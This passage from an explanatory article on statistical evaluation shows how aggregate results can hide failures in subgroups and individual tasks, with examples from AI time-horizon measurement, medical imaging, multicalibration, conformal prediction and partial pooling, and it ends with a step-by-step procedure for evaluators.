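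The fragile and sturdy tasks show how strong this effect can be. A Weibull curve that matches their pooled success rates at one hour and six hours has a κ of 0.66, within the range that Hamilton found for leading AI models, even though κ is exactly 1 for every task in the mixture. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, so differences between tasks probably explain at least part of the falling hazard in METR's data. The lower κ for humans may have a similar cause. The human results come from many people, only some of whom had the right expertise for a given task, whereas each AI result comes from one model.

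Systems may also recover from mistakes, and both explanations could be partly right. Researchers could tell them apart by running a system many times on the same long task and recording when each run first goes irreparably wrong. If the hazard still fell within single tasks, the mix of tasks couldn't explain that fall.

The choice of curve matters most for people who need high reliability. For a system with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 99% horizon is 1.7 minutes if κ is 1 but about six seconds if κ is 0.6. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve, and that the data can't show which is right.

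### How much the choice of tasks matters

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared about a dozen curves by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull curve and most versions of METR's own curve did about equally well. A version of METR's curve with the same steepness for every AI system did best.

Fitting one curve to very different tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours. The model's few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, which pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks.

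Task selection had an even larger effect. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the same model's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because this removed a few optimisation tasks on which the model did especially well. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two, but difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. Raising an AI system's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold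 increases.

The trend over time is more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people who attempted a task and failed. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate.

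By 2026 the best models were approaching the limits of the old task set, which METR considered unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's original plot had shown horizons doubling every four months. The updated plot adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

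The same update included open-ended work, where the results were weaker. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on software tasks may therefore not apply to such work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

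### Smooth training curves and sudden learning

Developers track a model's training by its loss, a measure of prediction error averaged over a lot of data. The loss usually falls smoothly, which could reflect gradual learning or many sudden gains at different times.

Levi describes a simple model of this kind, which Hutter introduced in 2021. The data contain many features, and a system gets each one wrong until it first appears in training and right ever after. If a feature makes up a share θ of the examples, the chance that the system hasn't met it after n examples is (1 − θ)^n, the same expression as for failing n tries at a problem. The expected error adds this up over all features, weighted by how common each one is:

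expected error = Σ θ·(1 − θ)^n

Suppose the most common feature is four times as common as the second, nine times as common as the third, and so on. The average error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The average error follows a smooth power law even though the system learns every feature in a single step.

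Psychologists found a similar pattern in animals. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam reported that the gradual learning curves in several standard experiments came from averaging over the group. Individual animals often improved abruptly, but at different times.

There is some evidence that language models also learn suddenly. Catherine Olsson and co-authors at Anthropic reported in 2022 that models acquire "induction heads" within a short period early in training. These components help models continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply at the same time, and the change left a small bump in the loss curve. The evidence that the components caused the improvement was strongest for small models.

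In 2023 Eric Michaud and co-authors trained small networks on a set of artificial subtasks. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. As real language models got larger, their loss dropped suddenly on some individual words but fell gradually on others. Hutter's model therefore shows how sudden learning can produce a smooth curve, but it doesn't show that most learning in language models is sudden.

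Apparent jumps can also come from how researchers score a skill. Schaeffer and two co-authors argued in 2023 that many seemingly sudden abilities of larger models resulted from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. The model improves steadily, but a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes the ability seem to appear suddenly.

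Average loss can fall smoothly whether a model learns individual skills suddenly, gradually or in a mixture of both ways. Researchers can learn more by tracking skills separately with scores that give partial credit, but what they find still depends on how finely they divide those skills. A gradual curve for arithmetic might combine a sudden gain in carrying digits with a later sudden gain in borrowing them.

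## How to detect individual-level error behind a good average

To find errors hidden by an average, an evaluator has to break it into results for smaller groups, individual people or single tasks. How detailed this breakdown can be depends on the data. Comparing a few groups requires a record of who belongs to each. Searching thousands of overlapping groups also requires a great many known outcomes, and checking one person or task usually requires repeated observations of that person or task.

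### Comparing known groups

The simplest method is to calculate the error in each group and report the worst result alongside the average. Suppose a test catches a disease in 95% of 900 patients who have the common form and 50% of 100 who have a rare form, or 90.5% overall. An update raises detection of the common form to 97% but lowers detection of the rare form to 40%. The overall rate rises to 91.3%, so a developer who looked only at the average would release the update without seeing that the worst group's result had fallen.

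Comparing results across groups works only if someone has recorded the groups that matter. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays with an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

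About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test data had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain important unlabelled subgroups.

They tried several ways of finding such subgroups. A specialist can list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test data accordingly. This labelling showed that a model that detected 98% of hip fractures overall caught only 90% of the subtle ones, but the method can't reveal a subgroup the specialist didn't think of. Reading through the errors, as the radiologist did, can reveal unexpected subgroups, although a rare one may produce too few errors for anyone to see a pattern.

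A computer can also cluster images by the model's internal representation of them and flag the clusters with many errors. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster, which would have been a strong clue that the model did worse on images without drains. The same method barely separated the subgroups in a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so a difference in how images were taken may cause errors without showing up in the network's representation.

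The chest drain problem has persisted in newer models. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested six medical image models pretrained on large collections for others to adapt. With a simple classifier added, the models had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.96 for pneumothorax. On small pneumothoraces without a chest drain, they did no better than guessing.

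The study's data show that a model can fail in this way and still score well. Tubes appeared in 74% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 11% of those without. Classifying the X-rays only by whether a tube was present would have given an AUC of 0.81. Small pneumothoraces without a tube made up only 6% of all pneumothoraces. A model that ranked these at random but had an AUC of 0.95 for the rest would have scored 0.92 overall.

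A gap between groups doesn't always mean that a model has learned the wrong thing. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* reports that one product detected 97% of large pneumothoraces, 45% of small ones and 61% overall. Small ones are harder for anyone to see. To judge the software, a hospital would have to compare it with doctors on pneumothoraces of the same size.

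Most methods for fixing these errors also require knowing the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that methods for training a model to do well on its worst group generally assume that developers can identify the groups, but the failures that matter to doctors don't always follow the categories in the records.

### Searching many overlapping groups

A few broad groups can be too coarse even when the records are good. Suppose a bank gives everyone in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated there, but it turns down residents who would almost certainly repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration to deal with cases like this. The basic algorithm can start from any existing model:

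1. Choose a collection of groups, such as every combination of two recorded traits, and set aside data with known outcomes.
2. Search for a group and a range of scores in which the average prediction differs from the actual rate by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Shift the predictions for those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Suppose a model gives everyone a 20% risk, and the population consists of two equal groups with rates of 10% and 30%. An overall calibration check finds no error. The search finds that the first group's actual rate is 10%, so the algorithm lowers that group's predictions to 10%. It then raises the second group's predictions to 30%.

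Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The reduction is

share of people corrected × (size of the correction)²

Each correction lowers the error by 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.005, so the two together reduce it from 0.16 to 0.15. The process has to end because the error can't fall below zero. If the algorithm ignores differences under 5 points and slices with less than 1% of the people, every correction lowers the error by at least 0.000025, so the algorithm can make at most 6,400 corrections.

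The clinical example of two equally accurate models shows why the algorithm searches within ranges of scores. If it started from the blood-pressure model and searched by family history, it would split the people with scores of 25% into groups with scores of 38% and 12%, and those with scores of 8% into groups with scores of 12% and 4%. If it started from the family-history model and searched by blood pressure, it would reach the same four predictions, so the choice of model would no longer change anyone's predicted risk.

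No algorithm can calibrate its predictions for every possible group. The people who will have a heart attack are a group too, and predictions calibrated for them would have to be perfect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only for groups that are large enough and that a reasonably simple rule can identify from the records.

### Whether the corrections help

Multicalibration corrections often make little difference to a model that is already well calibrated overall. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data such as census and credit records, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. For simple neural networks, the algorithms did not significantly reduce calibration error in the worst-calibrated group.

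They helped more with images and text. In one test on images of tissue, the worst group's calibration error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. In a test on online comments, it fell from 0.06 to 0.043. Isotonic regression, an older method that ignores groups and fits a single rising curve from scores to actual rates, did better on the comments, lowering the error to 0.032.

Multicalibration also uses data that could have trained the original model. On mortgage records, Hansen and colleagues got the best worst-group calibration by setting aside 40% of the training data, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon's *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), halving the tolerated error takes about 16 times as many cases with standard versions of the algorithm, and would take about eight times as many even with the best possible method.

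Large companies have more data to spare, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses a version of this method on hundreds of models, described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). Meta's engineers often struggled to say which groups needed protection, so they only have to give MCGrad a list of traits. It trains small decision trees on those traits and the model's current prediction, so a tree can isolate, say, young users in one country with scores near 20%. Each round starts from the previous round's corrected predictions, and training stops when the error on separate data no longer falls.

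In live A/B tests of 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better than the existing calibration method on 24. In a separate comparison of 120 models, it improved log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, for 88.7%. The median improvement in log loss was only 1.4%, but the median model's calibration error fell by more than half.

These production results are averages over all users, so they show that correcting groups improved the models overall, but not how well calibrated the worst group was afterwards. Tests on 11 public datasets give better evidence about groups. MCGrad reduced the researchers' measure of the worst miscalibration in any group by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression.

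Calibration got at least 7.6% worse for about a tenth of the 120 models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the poor results and traced most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing on different populations. They also warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse if the population changes after training.

The two studies disagree about whether isotonic regression is nearly as good. They used different algorithms, and Meta searched a far larger set of groups than the 10 to 20 that Hansen and colleagues named. Trying isotonic regression first makes sense for a hospital with a few thousand records, while a company with millions of users has more to gain from the full search.

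### Ranges that fail some groups

Some models predict a range instead of a single number. Suppose a model's ranges contain the true value for 95% of the people in a group that makes up 80% of the population, and for 70% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the model meets a 90% coverage target even though its ranges miss the true value for 30% of the people in the smaller group.

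Conformal prediction is a common way to guarantee how often prediction ranges contain the true result across a population. Suppose a clinic wants to predict how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. It builds a model, tests it on 99 patients it had set aside, and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 6 units, the clinic gives each new patient the model's prediction plus or minus 6. A new patient's error is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being at most 6 units. This holds however poor the model is, as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99.

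Patients would rather have a guarantee for people exactly like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why they can't have one. Earlier researchers had proved that if a method guarantees at least 90% coverage for almost every exact combination of traits, whatever the population is like, its ranges must be infinitely wide on average. The exceptions are combinations that a nonzero share of people have, such as being a woman with blood group A.

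Precise measurements almost never repeat, so the data may contain no earlier patient with exactly this woman's weight, age and blood pressure. Learning about her from patients with similar measurements requires assuming that outcomes change smoothly from one patient to the next. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that researchers have proved similar results for ranges meant to contain the average or median outcome among people with exactly the same traits.

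Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups nobody has thought of. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges wide enough to cover 99.5% of people overall. Even if the 0.5% who fall outside all belonged to the same tenth of the population, coverage there would still be 95%. The researchers proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, these ranges are about 43% wider than ordinary 95% ranges, and they are wider still if very large errors are more common.

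The clinic can get useful guarantees for groups it names in advance. For example, it can rank the errors separately for patients under 25 and for everyone else, and give each group its own margin. If a patient belongs to several overlapping groups, it can use the widest of their margins. Each group needs at least nine patients for a 90% guarantee. The guarantee is still an average over the group, so some people under 25 may have much lower coverage than others.

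### Observing the same person or task again

If an evaluator has several observations of each person, they can look for lasting differences without knowing what causes them. The usual tool is a multilevel model. In its simplest form,

observation = overall average + person's lasting difference + noise

The model estimates how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between people and how much from noise within each person. If almost none comes from lasting differences, the overall average suits everyone about equally well.

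A more detailed version tests whether a relation differs between people. In *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Gloster, Nadler and colleagues (2024) followed 51 psychiatric inpatients who rated skills such as mindfulness, and how much their symptoms made them suffer, once a week for eight weeks. For each skill, the researchers compared two models that allowed patients to differ in their usual level of suffering. Only one also allowed the link between the skill and suffering to vary between patients. The comparison showed that the strength of this link differed from patient to patient.

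Gloster and colleagues then drew a straight line through each patient's ratings and grouped patients with similar lines, deliberately making no allowance for noise. This is riskier because a line through only eight ratings partly reflects chance, so some of the groups might not reappear in new data. The groups helped predict well-being at the end of treatment, but the sample was small and the researchers had chosen the grouping rule partly by looking at the resulting graphs.

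AI systems are easier to study this way because an evaluator can reset one and give it the same task again. Suppose a system tries each of 200 tasks ten times and succeeds 70% of the time overall. Its success rates on individual tasks will vary partly by chance. The variance of its true success rates is approximately

(V − m(1 − m)/n) / (1 − 1/n)

where V is the variance of the observed success rates, m is the overall success rate and n is the number of runs per task. If V is 0.10, the result is (0.10 − 0.021)/0.9, or 0.088, which is a standard deviation of about 30 points. The 70% average is then a poor guide to any single task. If chance explained all the variation, V would be about 0.021 and the result would be close to zero.

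A court sees what happens after a defendant's release only once, so n is 1. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so V equals m(1 − m) whether or not everyone has the same risk, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A second release of the same defendant would not be a repeat measurement, because he would be older and have a different record.

Repeated runs are useful only if their results can differ. If the developer has turned off the randomness in a system's answers, all ten runs will give the same answer, and the evaluator should vary the wording of the task instead. The method also depends on keeping the observations separate, so it matters whether developers record each rater's identity and release results for every run of every item.

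### Noise and false alarms

Splitting an average into subgroups leaves less data for each one. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared screening with and without AI in 45,602 women and found no notable differences across 29 subgroups, but 25 of those subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. On X-ray machines made by Siemens, the process with AI caught 5.7 percentage points fewer cancers, or two out of 35. The 95% confidence interval ran from no difference to a loss of 14.3 points, which is too imprecise to show whether the system performs acceptably on those machines.

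The worst of many small groups usually looks worse than it is. Suppose a system has the same 80% chance of catching any cancer in each of 30 clinics, and each clinic has 16 patients with cancer. The chance that it will catch nine or fewer of the 16 cancers in at least one clinic is still 56%. If a report gave that clinic's detection rate, which would be 56% or lower, without the number of patients, readers would wrongly conclude that the system had a serious fault there.

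Significance tests have a similar problem. If an evaluator tests 29 independent groups at the usual 5% level and no real differences exist, there is a 77% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 29 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it makes real problems in small groups harder to detect. When new data are available, it is usually better to treat the first results as possible problems and retest those groups on the new data.

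### Borrowing from the average

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between a clinic's own unreliable figure and the average over all clinics. Partial pooling combines them, as in the earlier examples of a mood app and an AI system that adds up invoices:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between clinics, and s is the standard deviation of the noise in one clinic's result. A multilevel model estimates both from the data.

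Suppose true detection rates vary across clinics around an average of 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a clinic with 16 cancers, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so w, the weight on the clinic's own result, is 25/(25 + 100), or 20%. If the system caught nine of the 16, the best estimate of its true rate there is about 75%, much closer to the average than to the observed 56%.

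For clinics with 16 cancers, an evaluator's estimate is typically off by 10 points when based on the clinic's own result, 5 points when based on the overall average and 4.5 points when based on both. The average is therefore useful evidence about an individual clinic, even though the clinics really differ.

This advantage also holds only on average. If one small clinic has a faulty scanner and the system's true detection rate there is 55%, partial pooling would make the clinic look almost normal. Reporting the raw count next to the estimate lets a reader see that the system missed seven of 16 cancers. The evaluator can also pull each clinic's estimate towards the average for clinics with the same type of scanner, which is a better reference than the overall average if scanner type affects the results.

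None of these methods can detect a difference between people that isn't reflected in the data. In the multicalibration example, suppose nobody had recorded which of the two groups each person belonged to, or anything related to it, and each person had only one outcome. A prediction of 20% for everyone would then be calibrated in every group an evaluator could test, even though it was off by 10 percentage points for every person.

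### Good for measuring a group, bad for labelling a person

Predictions that are unfit for decisions about individuals can still be good enough for measuring a group. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, discuss researchers who want to measure discrimination but don't know anyone's gender, often because the law or privacy concerns kept an organisation from collecting it. They can estimate it from data such as first names, a practice called imputation. In 2013, American regulators similarly used estimates of borrowers' race to look for discrimination in car loans.

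Suppose a company hires 10% of the women and 20% of the men who apply. The evaluator knows only the applicants' names and how often people with each name are women.

| Applicants | Women | Men | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with names that are 70% female | 700 | 300 | 130 (13%) |
| 1,000 with names that are 10% female | 100 | 900 | 190 (19%) |

If the evaluator labels everyone with the more likely gender, 400 people get the wrong label and the apparent gap in hiring is 6 points instead of 10. Using the probabilities directly recovers the true gap without labeling anyone. The hiring rate falls by 6 points as the share of women rises by 60 points, so a rise from 0% to 100% corresponds to a fall of 10 points.

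Dong and Wang recommend using such probabilities, but only to draw conclusions about the aggregate. They note that the statistical case for this depends on the probabilities being calibrated. The calculation above also assumes that the company treats all women alike, whatever their names, and all men alike. The calculation infers a difference between individuals from group percentages, as the sociologists Robinson criticised did, and can fail for the same reason.

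Dong and Wang argue that in a study of CV screening, the gender that recruiters perceive from a name matters, not how applicants identify. They would build the estimates from surveys of recruiters and describe the results as perceived gender. For example, recruiters might reject anyone whose name looks female to them, including men.

Dong and Wang object to labelling individuals mainly because it assigns people a gender instead of letting them state their own, which does particular harm to transgender and nonbinary people. A better model might mislabel 40 people instead of 400, but this objection would still apply. They therefore consider all gender prediction illegitimate to some degree. They would accept imputation only when it helps to fight discrimination and no reasonable alternative exists, such as records in which people state their own gender. They also warn that imputation is unsuitable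 for measuring discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people.

### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator with a good overall result could check it in this order:

1. Write down who or what the result will apply to, and choose a measure of the error that would harm them most, such as missed cancers.
2. List the important groups before looking at the results, with help from someone who knows the work. A radiologist might think of chest drains when a programmer wouldn't.
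3. Report the average, the worst group and the number of cases in every group. Add confidence intervals, and use partial pooling for the small groups.
4. Read a sample of the errors. If many share an unrecorded feature, label it in the test data and measure the error again.
5. If there are thousands of known outcomes, search for combinations of traits and scores where the predictions are off. Test any correction on separate data against a simpler method such as isotonic regression.
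6. Where possible, observe the same people or tasks at least twice, and estimate how much of the variation lasts.
7. Test suspicious groups again on new data, and say which groups were too small or too poorly recorded to check.
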